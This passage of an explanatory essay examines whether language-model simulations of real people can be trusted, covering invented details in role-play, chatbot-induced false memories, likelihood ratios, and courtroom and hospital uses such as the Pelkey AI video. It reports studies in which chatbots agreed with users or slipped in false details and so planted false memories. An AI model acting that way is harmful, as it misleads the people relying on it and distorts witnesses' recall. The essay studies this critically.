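Renze tested whether giving a model the records would help, using 60 of the days. Without the records, two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, wrote 120 entries in total, none of which contained a verified scene. Renze then gave GPT-5.4 a few short passages from her records for each day and told it to use only supported material and to say when it lacked the information. Of its 60 scenes, 10 were verified and 50 failed.

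The test changed the material and the instruction together, so it can't separate their effects. It was also a hard test of both, because a simple keyword search chose the passages to fit the day's quotation, and the template called for an anecdote every day, whether or not the passages contained one.

Other studies test whether models can decline to answer a question. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) had models play 40 real and fictional characters and answer multiple-choice questions, with "I cannot answer that question" among the options. Some questions presupposed something impossible, such as what Shakespeare does when his smartphone battery dies. In 65 per cent of these cases, GPT-4o correctly said, when asked separately, that the character did not know of the object, but still answered the question about it. GPT-5.5 did this in 4.5 per cent of cases. Newer models have become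 better at rejecting absurd presuppositions, but the lawyer's question is harder to reject because a meeting with a bank manager is plausible.

GPT-5.5 did much worse when the question concerned a modern person or fictional character. A model playing Shakespeare might deny knowing Beth Harmon, the chess player in *The Queen's Gambit*, and then correctly name the man who taught her to play. In 88 per cent of such cases, GPT-5.5 denied knowing the person or character and then answered the question anyway. Its answer was usually correct, but the person it was playing could not have known it. In the same way, Dorothy's simulation might "remember" something about her bank that the model had learned from a newspaper.

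The same thing can happen with facts in the prompt. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote scenes containing speech that a character could not hear or understand. When playing the character, eleven open models used what was said in most of their replies, although most of these models could correctly state what the character had perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely used it. But when Zhang changed the layout and wording of the prompt, the rate at which one of those five, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used the speech rose from zero to 21 percentage points above guessing.

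Models asked to filter out the forbidden facts themselves also dropped information that the character was allowed to use. The drop was 29 percentage points for speech in foreign languages and 41 for private messages. When Zhang left the forbidden facts out of the prompt, the leaks stopped and the loss of allowed information was under 4 points. A builder who has the bank's internal file should therefore keep it out of Dorothy's prompt, though removing what the model learned in training is much harder.

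A simulation can also be wrong to abstain. When someone's records are too long for a prompt, builders use systems that summarise, store and search them. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how these systems lose information, for example by shortening "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts". In its tests on invented people, retrieving more passages or using a stronger model helped little and sometimes made results worse. If Dorothy's simulation says that her records don't mention a refund, the search may have missed the passage that does.

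### What a correct detail proves

Suppose the bank's files later confirm that the manager promised a refund within thirty days. If Dorothy had mentioned the thirty days in her interview, the simulation only repeated her, and its reply adds nothing to the transcript. The match with the files would then not show that the simulation had captured her memory.

If she hadn't, the detail came from somewhere else. The meeting could affect the model's output only by leaving a trace in some text, such as the interview or a news report about the bank's refunds that was in the training data. Otherwise the model guessed, perhaps because thirty days is a common period for refunds, and guesses are sometimes right. In symbols:

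P(M | S, R, T) = P(M | R, T)

The simulation's statement that the manager made the promise gives no reason to change an estimate of how likely it is that he did, if that estimate already takes full account of the source material and the text the model was trained on.

A detective can find out what happened from traces, and a model may well be good at spotting clues that most readers would miss. Dorothy's transcript might contain, for example, a remark that she gave the bank until the end of the month before closing her account. The clue itself would then be the evidence, and the lawyer could quote it and argue about what it means.

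Nobody can take full account of *T* in practice, so a simulated detail may still usefully prompt the lawyer to look for a letter or an old news story. If the search finds nothing, the simulation provides no independent support for the detail, whereas Dorothy's own account would, because she was in the room.

### Human memory errs too

People can also be wrong about their own past. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024) cites an analysis of eight studies in which researchers suggested to 423 people that an invented event had happened to them. About 30 per cent formed a false memory of it. Like a simulation, then, a person can describe a whole scene that never took place, and may sincerely believe it did.

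This 30 per cent can't fairly be compared with Renze's 96.7 per cent, because the first is the share of people who came to remember something false after deliberate suggestion, and the second is the share of scenes that written records could not confirm. The more useful difference is that the event itself helped to form a witness's memory, so the memory can be right even when no document supports it.

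Conversation with a language model can also make human memory worse. Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had come on foot. The questions came in a written survey, from a scripted chatbot, or from a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. The team had told the language-model chatbot to agree with people and reinforce what they said. A control group went straight to the memory test.

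| Questioning before the memory test | False memories at once | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five misleading points, averaged over the people in each group. People questioned by the chatbot with a language model at first had more than three times as many false memories as the control group, which was not questioned. After a week they had less than twice as many, because the control group's memories had got worse by themselves. The people questioned by this chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

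*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in 180 people who had read a news article. Those who then discussed it with a chatbot that mixed in false details had more false memories of the article than those who read a misleading summary. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the chatbot group also recalled the fewest true points.

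The chatbots in both experiments were designed to mislead people, but other chatbots have helped witnesses. Dando and Adam report in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* that people remembered more in later interviews if a chatbot had first taken a brief account from them. In *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children*, children recalled a staged event more accurately after a language model, rather than a person, had put them at ease. The danger seems to come from the details a chatbot supplies, and a simulation supplies details when someone asks it about the past.

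### Asking the simulation first

In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used simulations of someone who had died, in most cases a relative. One woman showed an old photograph to the simulation of her grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman had no memory of this and could not tell whether she had forgotten it or the simulation had made it up. One man excused his simulated uncle's lapses on the grounds that old people forget things. Interviews like these show that a mistake doesn't necessarily end a user's sense of talking to the person, though they can't show how common such confusion is.

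Suppose Dorothy's sister consults the simulation before she talks to the lawyer. It mentions the thirty days, and a month later she sincerely recalls Dorothy telling her about them. The lawyer could then mistake her memory for independent confirmation of a detail the simulation invented. Dorothy herself could be even more likely to form a false memory, because the simulation's account is in her own voice and surrounded by things she really said. None of these experiments tested people with a simulation of themselves or of a relative, so the size of the risk is unknown.

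People may also ask a model for the missing details. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, had 28 people watch a short video of a robbery and write a witness statement with help from GPT. Some who used the ordinary version asked it for details they might have missed, although it had not seen the video. The study had no group that wrote without AI, so it can't show whether the help made participants' memories worse.

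The safest course is for Dorothy and her sister to give their own accounts, separately, before either consults the simulation. If one of them has already used it, the lawyer needs the full record of that conversation to see which details came up there first. Even then, the record can't show whether she would have remembered them on her own.

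## How much weight should one simulated answer carry?

Dorothy's town may close its main street to cars on Saturdays, and a campaigner wants to know whether she would support it. About 60 per cent of comparable people would say yes, and a simulation of her predicts that she would too. The campaigner should now be more than 60 per cent confident that she would say yes. How much more depends on how often such simulations predict yes for people who would say yes and for people who would say no.

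### From accuracy to weight

Suppose testers have simulated 100 comparable people and then asked the people themselves.

| | Person says yes | Person says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicts yes | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| Simulation predicts no | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The simulations predict yes for 80 per cent of the people who say yes and for 40 per cent of those who say no, so they are right about 72 of the 100 people. Of the 64 people with a simulated yes, 48 really say yes, so a simulated yes raises the probability that Dorothy says yes from 60 to 75 per cent. A simulated no lowers it to 33 per cent, because only 12 of the 36 people with a simulated no say yes.

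The likelihood ratio expresses this weight as a single number. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio of a simulated yes = 80% ÷ 40% = 2

likelihood ratio of a simulated no = 20% ÷ 60% = 1/3

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The odds of a yes start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 2 doubles them to 3 to 1, which is a 75 per cent chance. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A simulation that predicts yes for everybody has a ratio of 1, because it predicts yes for 100 per cent of the people who say yes and 100 per cent of those who say no. Its answer carries no weight, even though it is right 60 per cent of the time.

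The starting probability matters too. The campaigner might instead ask whether Dorothy would ban private cars from the whole town, which only 2 per cent of comparable people support. If the simulations make errors at the same rates, a simulated yes still has a ratio of 2, but it raises the probability that she supports the ban to only about 4 per cent. Among 1,000 such people, the simulations would predict yes for 16 of the 20 supporters and 392 of the 980 opponents. The ratio would have to be 49 for a simulated yes to make her as likely to support the ban as to oppose it.

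### Why average accuracy is not enough

The same accuracy is compatible with very different weights. In every row below, 60 per cent of people say yes.

| Simulated yes among people who say yes | Simulated yes among people who say no | Accuracy | Probability after a simulated yes | Probability after a simulated no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 72% | 75% | 33% |
| 100% | 70% | 72% | 68% | 0% |
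| 60% | 10% | 72% | 90% | 40% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | never occurs |

Accuracy also varies between questions, which an average doesn't show. In their first version, which used GPT-4o, Park and colleagues reported results for each survey question. Interview-based simulations matched 98 per cent of answers about using the web, but their correlation with people's answers was −0.01, so they were no help in identifying the few people who answered differently. On political views, they matched only 55 per cent of answers, but the correlation was 0.84 because most of the wrong answers were close. With Claude Opus 5.5, accuracy ranged from 80 per cent on background and work to 61 per cent on confidence in institutions, the group that includes Dorothy's question about banks.

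Errors can also affect some people more than others. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two models predict how American survey respondents voted in three presidential elections from traits such as race, education and ideology. The models predicted roughly 85 per cent of individual votes correctly. But for some groups the predicted vote share was wrong by 10 points or more, because the errors mostly went in the same direction. If a model predicts too many Democratic votes among people like Dorothy, its prediction that she votes Democratic carries less weight than its overall accuracy suggests.

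If the campaigner based the 60 per cent on women of Dorothy's age, education and politics, the "comparable" people used to calculate the likelihood ratio must share those traits too. A demographic simulation based on the same traits can't tell these people apart, so its likelihood ratio within the group is 1. Treating its yes as further evidence would count those traits twice.

### Ten runs are not ten witnesses

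If the campaigner ran the simulation ten times, whatever misled the first run would probably mislead the rest, because all ten use the same transcript and the same model. Doubling the odds for each of ten yeses would put the probability above 99.9 per cent, but that calculation is right only if each run makes its errors independently.

Park and colleagues ran their interview-based simulations of 200 people twice. The simulations repeated 96 per cent of their answers to the social survey, far more than the people did. Since such simulations matched only about 69 per cent of people's answers, they must have repeated most of their mistakes.

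A standard formula estimates how many independent opinions a set of N opinions is worth:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones. Ten runs with a correlation of 0.9 would be worth 1.1.

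Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. These models were not simulating anyone. Nine models simulating Dorothy would also share her transcript, which could make their errors even more alike.

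Repeated runs are still useful for estimating how likely the model is to give a particular answer. Seven yeses in ten runs suggest a probability of about 70 per cent for yes. But as Qi and colleagues point out, a majority vote won't correct a mistake that recurs in every run.

### When the simulation gives a probability

A simulation can also give a probability instead of a yes or no. Its probabilities are calibrated if, for example, the person says yes in about 75 per cent of the cases where it gives 75 per cent. The campaigner could use the figure directly if testers had checked the calibration on similar questions and similar people.

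The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, shows that other things matter besides calibration. Lower scores are better. These are the scores for three ways of forecasting the answers of the 100 people in the first table, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0.

| Forecast | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for everyone | Yes | 0.24 |
| 75% after a simulated yes, 33% after a simulated no | Yes | 0.20 |
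| 100% after a simulated yes, 0% after a simulated no | No | 0.28 |

The last two rows use the same simulated answers. When those answers are presented as certainties, they score worse than a forecast that ignores the individual. The forecast in the first row is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish Dorothy from her neighbours, so calibration alone is not a reason to give a forecast weight.

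Park and colleagues found this pattern in their simulations' stated probabilities. Demographic, interview-based and combined simulations were all well calibrated, but their Brier skill scores were only 0.03, 0.21 and 0.28, where zero means no better than forecasting the sample's percentages. (The second forecast in the table has a skill score of 0.17.) The good calibration is encouraging, but it is an average across 150 questions, and overconfidence on one subject can cancel out underconfidence on another.

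### Six tests before relying on an answer

Each of these tests can reveal a failure that the others may miss.

| Test | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Held-out questions of the same kind, answered by the same person | The method works for other subjects or other people, but not here |
| Comparison with the common-answer baseline and a demographic simulation | The score reflects people in general, or a type of person |
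| The same question in different words and with other versions of the model | The answer depends on phrasing, or on one version |
| Stated probabilities and freedom to abstain | Guesses look as certain as well-supported answers |
| A record of source material, prompts and discarded runs | The prompt contained the answer, or someone chose the run they liked |
| Questions and scoring rules fixed in advance | Someone picked the questions after seeing which ones came out well |

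The simulation has to be tested on Dorothy because she may be an exception, but that test gives only a rough result. If her simulation gets 29 of 40 held-out questions right, its true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be from 57 to 84 per cent. The likelihood ratio therefore has to come mainly from tests on many comparable people, with Dorothy's own answers used to check that the method doesn't fail badly for her.

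A new version of a model needs a new test, even if it is better overall. When Park and colleagues moved from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5, accuracy on the social survey rose by 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points for every type of simulation. But in the economic games, the interview-based simulations correlated slightly less with people's choices, and the spread of the demographic simulations fell from 94 to 70 per cent of the human spread. Stable answers don't prove accuracy either, because a simulation can give the same wrong answer under every wording.

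A simulation that declined every question whose answer the interview neither stated nor implied would lose some real information. On those questions, the Stanford simulations were still about 5 points more accurate than demographic ones, compared with 9 points overall. Testers who let simulations abstain should therefore report how many questions each one answered as well as how many it got right.

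Discarded runs matter because a determined user can nearly always get the answer they want by rerunning the simulation. If the model answers yes only 10 per cent of the time, ten runs will produce at least one yes about 65 per cent of the time. Someone who sees only that run cannot know about the other nine. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026), which concerns computer models of patients in clinical trials, recommends version control and an audit trail for every update, and decision rules fixed beforehand. It also recommends returning to the first step, defining the use and its risks, as the use changes.

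When researchers fix their questions in advance, readers can see which predictions failed. Park and colleagues registered a prediction that simulations based on interviews would outperform random guessing, simulations based on demographics, and simulations based on a short self-description. The prediction held for the social survey and for a personality test that the participants also took, but it failed for the economic games. If the team had chosen its tests afterwards, it could have left the games out.

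De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues argue in *A digital twin should make a risky claim* (*Nature Physics*, 2026) that a replica counts as a digital twin only if researchers can update it, test it against interventions and show when it fails. The prediction "Dorothy has mixed feelings about the street" is hard to test because it would fit almost anything she said. A more specific prediction, which could turn out wrong, is that Dorothy will say yes, with a probability of 75 per cent, and will change her mind if the number 9 bus has to take another route. Researchers could test the second half by telling Dorothy about the bus and asking her again.

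Passing such tests never proves a simulation correct. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) consider simulations that predict how a real process will respond to interventions. They use real data to check statements that must be true if the simulation is correct. A false statement shows that something is wrong with the simulation and may show where not to trust it. But they explain that even a simulation that passes many checks could still have an error that none of them would catch.

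### What the answer measures

Even a simulation that predicts Dorothy's answers well may reveal little about her if the answers do not measure what someone wants to know. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity. A construct is a quality nobody can observe directly, such as extraversion or trust in institutions. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores support conclusions about that quality.

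*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) applies two established parts of this idea to simulations. The first, construct representation, is about the process that produces an answer. Dorothy may distrust banks because of a quarrel she remembers, whereas a model works from patterns in text. If the prompt gives someone's age as 65, the model may also change its assumptions about their health, income and retirement. The second, nomothetic span, is about how scores relate to other measures. If a questionnaire measures trust in institutions, low scorers should also differ in other ways that the theory predicts, and their simulations should show the same relationships.

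The simulations in their study passed some of these checks and failed others. On 17 tasks from *Twin-2K-500*, accuracy was between 68 and 72 per cent, depending on the model. But across people, most correlations between simulated and real answers to a single question were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were within the range that random answers would produce. The simulations also seemed to reach their answers differently from people. When people estimate the number of African countries, their estimates tend to drift towards any figure they have just seen, whereas simulations by one model, Qwen 2.5 Max, gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95 per cent of cases.

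Simulations given richer material, especially material relevant to personality, produced personality scores closer to people's. But for more than half of the questions in one of the two questionnaires tested, the link between the answer and the trait was stronger or weaker in simulations than in people. A person and a simulation could therefore get the same openness score from different patterns of answers. Zhang and Ma conclude that the simulations' scores are predictions specific to a model, and that researchers should not use them interchangeably with human measurements.

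The weight of a simulated answer depends on whether it is used as evidence of what Dorothy would say or of what she thinks. The campaigner may care only about her answer, but a friend may want to know her opinion. Suppose 90 per cent of people who favour the closure say yes, and 20 per cent of those who don't favour it also say yes, out of politeness. If the simulation provides evidence of her opinion only through what she would say, a simulated yes with a likelihood ratio of 2 for her answer has a ratio of about 1.6 for her opinion.

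### Relatives and experts

Hardly anyone puts a sister or a family doctor through six tests before asking what Dorothy would say, so it may seem unfair to require them of a simulation. An untested person's prediction doesn't automatically deserve more weight than a simulation's. The sister's prediction also has a likelihood ratio, and without a test nobody knows whether it is higher than 2. Her confidence is a poor guide to this, just as confidence was a poor guide for the friends who judged the Personal Imitation Game.

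But this is a reason to be more careful with relatives while staying just as careful with simulations. The fairest way to compare them would be to ask the sister and the simulation the same held-out questions and check both against Dorothy's answers. If the simulation did better on local politics, the campaigner should prefer it on that subject unless the sister had specific knowledge, such as a remark Dorothy made last week, and in that case she could explain where she got it.

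If the sister underestimates how much people change, she misjudges the few people she is asked about. The same hidden bias in a widely used model would affect the simulations that all its users rely on. A simulation is also far easier to test, because testers can ask it hundreds of questions, more than most sisters would agree to answer. In the Stanford study, an answer cost about a third of a cent from an interview-based simulation and about 12 cents from a participant.

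## Could a simulation speak for someone in court or in hospital?

When a witness has died or a patient is unconscious, a court or hospital may have to work out what that person saw, meant or would have wanted. Relatives usually help by repeating what the person told them or by guessing, and a simulation can provide another guess. A judge would first have to decide whether a jury may hear that guess, whereas a doctor may have to act within the hour on whatever information there is.

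### A dead witness

Suppose Dorothy dies before her claim against the bank comes to trial in an American court. Her estate's lawyer wants the jury to hear a statement from her simulation that the manager promised a refund within thirty days. The lawyer offers the statement for its truth, as proof that the manager made the promise. The Federal Rules of Evidence apply in federal trials, and many states have similar rules.

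Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. The simulated promise may not meet this low standard, because a jury that has read the transcript would learn nothing new about the meeting from the simulation. A prediction of Dorothy's opinions or intentions would meet it more easily, because simulations have some track record of predicting opinions.

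The lawyer must also authenticate the exhibit, which under Rule 901 means producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the lawyer claims. A simulation offered as Dorothy's account of the meeting fails this test, because she never gave one. The lawyer can instead call it the output of a certain model, given this transcript and this question, and prove that with the computer logs, but the exhibit is then much less impressive. A deepfake, by contrast, is a fabricated recording that someone passes off as genuine. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that judges are considering rule changes to deal with deepfakes, although few cases have come up so far. A clip of an openly labelled simulation could become a deepfake if it circulated without the label.

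### Whose statement is it?

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as an assertion by a person. Dorothy never asserted that the manager promised her anything, and a language model is not a person, so under the rule's current wording the simulated reply isn't a statement, and so isn't hearsay. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), when it held that a map pin Google Earth had placed automatically was not hearsay.

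If the simulation repeats something Dorothy told her interviewer, however, the output contains her own out-of-court statement, and the hearsay rule applies to that statement. The rule has an exception for statements about a person's state of mind at the time, such as "I'm going to leave this bank". The exception doesn't cover a memory offered to prove the event remembered, unless the memory concerns the person's own will. Whether or not the exception applies, the lawyer would do better to offer the interview transcript.

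Suppose Dorothy's sister testifies about what the simulation told her when she asked about the refund. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees a gap in the rules for this kind of testimony, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He says nothing squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which of those statements a jury may hear.

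*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the federal judges' committee, takes a different view. It says that the hearsay rule probably doesn't fit AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That is a good reason to look for another safeguard, but it doesn't justify admitting the output. Nobody can cross-examine Dorothy after her death either, which is why the hearsay rule would exclude many of her statements.

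The Sixth Amendment also gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally can't use an absent witness's testimonial statement, such as a police interview, unless the witness is unavailable and the defence had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. Suppose prosecutors charge the bank manager with fraud and build a simulation from Dorothy's police interview. If the program doesn't count as a witness, they might argue that its output raises no confrontation problem, even though they couldn't read the interview itself to the jury.

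That argument would probably fail. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when an expert passes on an absent analyst's statements to support the expert's own opinion, and the statements support it only if they are true, the prosecution is using them for their truth. An expert who vouched for Dorothy's simulation would be relying on her police interview in much the same way.

### An expert's prediction

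The sister could tell the jury what she saw and heard, and offer some opinions based on it. The simulation perceived nothing, so a lawyer would most naturally present its output through an expert. Rule 702 requires the lawyer to show that the expert's evidence will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors a judge can consider, including whether anyone has tested the method, its known error rate, and whether other specialists accept it.

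Simulations do better here than one might expect, because several teams have tested them and published their error rates. But those rates come mostly from survey questions. An expert who cited them to support a prediction about Dorothy's business dealings would be assuming that accuracy on surveys carries over to business decisions. The Stanford simulations' accuracy on surveys did not carry over to economic games.

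Even if some output passed these tests, a judge could exclude it under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighed its value as proof. Jurors who hear Dorothy's turns of phrase, and perhaps her voice, may feel that they have heard from Dorothy. The danger would be smaller if an expert only stated that a model gives 70 per cent odds.

### Proposed Rule 707

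Rule 702 clearly covers experts who rely on AI, but not AI output that reaches the jury without an expert. The Advisory Committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and took public comments from August 2025 to February 2026. The draft applied the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony from a human witness. It exempted the output of basic scientific instruments, according to Law360.

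Some commenters thought the rule premature, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence was already entering criminal cases without experts. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Critics also feared that it would allow AI evidence with no human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

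In May 2026 the committee put the proposal on hold and revised the text. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The side offering the evidence would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice. The draft defines artificial intelligence broadly enough to include any system that makes predictions, so it would cover Dorothy's simulation.

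The rule is not in force in late 2026, and its prospects look poor. The committee planned a small conference on it for the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said no version could take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules. If Dorothy's sister testified today, the judge would have to use the older rules, especially Rule 403.

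Ontario's courts would probably exclude the simulated promise too, but under a different test. Canadian judges can admit hearsay outside the traditional exceptions if it is necessary and reliable enough. Because Dorothy is dead, evidence other than her testimony would be necessary. For reliability, judges look for a substitute for cross-examination or for circumstances that make the statement trustworthy, and an invented detail has neither. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported in early November that the province's Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text that month.

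### The Pelkey video

An Arizona court has already ruled on a video in which a dead man appeared to speak, although no language model predicted his words. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and was convicted of manslaughter at a retrial in 2025. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) describes the sentencing on 1 May that year. Ten people spoke on Pelkey's behalf and nearly 50 submitted written statements. His sister, Stacey Wales, also played a video in which an AI likeness of him addressed the court.

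Wales wrote the words, and AI supplied the face and the voice. According to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025), she had been struggling with her own statement but could hear in her head what her brother would say. She opened the script by explaining that this was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI, but she also called the video a true representation of who he was. She had him tell Horcasitas that they could have been friends in another life and that he believed in forgiveness.

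Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video, called it genuine, and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas. He also said he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence", then imposed 10.5 years, the longest term available. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

Wales's later account makes those remarks look worse. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) reports that Wales said at a Harvard event that she did not have the likeness forgive Horcasitas because she didn't know whether her brother would have. For the same reason, she left out any request for a particular sentence, although she wanted the maximum herself. If that is right, the judge heard forgiveness that she had deliberately left out, and took the lack of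 a sentencing request as a sign of her brother's wishes when she had omitted it because she didn't know them. Her account may have changed, though, since News-Press NOW described her in 2025 as knowing that he would have forgiven Horcasitas.

Horcasitas appealed, arguing that the lifelike recreation made imagined words seem authentic and gave them undue emotional weight. The state and the victim's family replied that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was like any other video shown at a sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state also argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and it was consistent with something he had written.

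On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that the judges objected to the synthetic part of the video, which presented his sister's imagined statements as coming directly from Pelkey, but not to the genuine footage of him. The court said this "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes the victim would have said and the victim's own voice. The opening explanation did not fix this. The court could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but found that the sentencing judge had relied on it, which made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

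Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports that Wales expects to deliver the same script at the new hearing, reading it aloud herself if necessary. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she said. Reading it herself would address the court's main objection, because the judge could see that the words are a sister's belief about her brother and judge them by how well she knew him.

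### Would a model's prediction fare better?

If a language model wrote the statement instead of Pelkey's grieving sister, it would still not be fully neutral, because somebody would choose the source material, the question and which of several replies to play. If the result addressed the court as Pelkey, it would also present imagined words as the victim's, which is what the Arizona judges objected to. Their reasoning applies less clearly to an expert who reports, in the expert's own voice, a model's estimate of a 70 per cent chance that Pelkey would have forgiven his killer, because that wording makes clear whose claim it is. The judge would then have to ask how often the model has been right about forgiveness, which is harder to test than its predictions about confidence in banks.

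The rules are also looser at sentencing than at trial. Guilt is already settled, the usual rules of evidence mostly don't apply, and Arizona lets victims give their statements in any digital format. Wales stressed that the family made the video only after the verdict and that no jury saw it. Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, so he could win only by showing a fundamental error. Since the video failed even under these conditions, prosecutors would have little hope of using something similar to prove guilt. But the ruling comes from one state's intermediate court, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

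In New York in 2025, a man tried to have an AI avatar argue his appeal without first explaining that it was not a real person, and a judge quickly stopped it, according to KVIA. The dispute was about who may address a court, not about evidence.

### What she meant by her will

The most natural use of a simulation in court would be in a dispute over a dead person's intentions, because intentions are closer to what simulations have been shown to predict. Suppose Dorothy's will leaves her savings to "my family", and her daughter and stepson disagree about whether that includes him. A court can't write Dorothy a new will based on what she would have wanted, because the law normally requires a will to be signed and witnessed. But many courts will consider evidence of what she meant by an unclear phrase, and the hearsay exception for a person's state of mind makes some of her own remarks about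 her will admissible.

If Dorothy referred to "my whole family, the boys included" in her interview, the lawyers can quote that remark. If she never mentioned the stepson, the simulation can only estimate what people like her tend to mean. That estimate would be worth hearing only if simulations had proved accurate on the same kind of question, tested with people who had made wills and could say what they had meant. It would also have to reflect what Dorothy meant when she signed the will, and an interview ten years later may reflect a quarrel that happened in between.

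One side may also have shaped the source material. Ontario's Evidence Act addresses a related problem. Someone with an interest in a dispute with an estate can't win on their own evidence about what happened before the death unless other material evidence supports it. If the stepson had supplied the emails for the simulation, its agreement with him should not count as supporting evidence.

### Choosing for a patient

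In a hospital, the question is what a patient would want, rather than whether a past event can be proved. Suppose Dorothy is unconscious after a severe stroke and can't breathe without a ventilator. If she recovers, she will probably be unable to live alone. The doctors need to know whether she would want to stay on the ventilator.

If Dorothy left written instructions that cover the situation, the doctors should normally follow them. If she did not, most American states let a surrogate decide, usually a relative or someone she appointed. The surrogate is supposed to use substituted judgment, making the choice Dorothy would have made if she could. A surrogate who would personally want the ventilator should still refuse it if Dorothy would have refused. The surrogate decides based on what seems best for her only when nobody can tell what she would have chosen.

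Courts sometimes require strong evidence of what a patient would have chosen. Nancy Cruzan was in a persistent vegetative state after a car crash, and her parents wanted to remove her feeding tube. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence that this was her wish. More of her friends then described conversations they remembered having with her, and a Missouri judge found that evidence sufficient. A simulation could not have provided this kind of evidence, because its output would have been a prediction of her choice rather than a memory of what she said.

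Ontario's Health Care Consent Act makes a similar distinction. A substitute decision-maker must follow a wish that the patient expressed while capable, if it applies to the circumstances. If there is no such wish, they must act in the patient's best interests, taking the patient's values and beliefs into account. Dorothy didn't express the simulated wish herself, so at most it could help someone understand her values.

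### How well relatives guess

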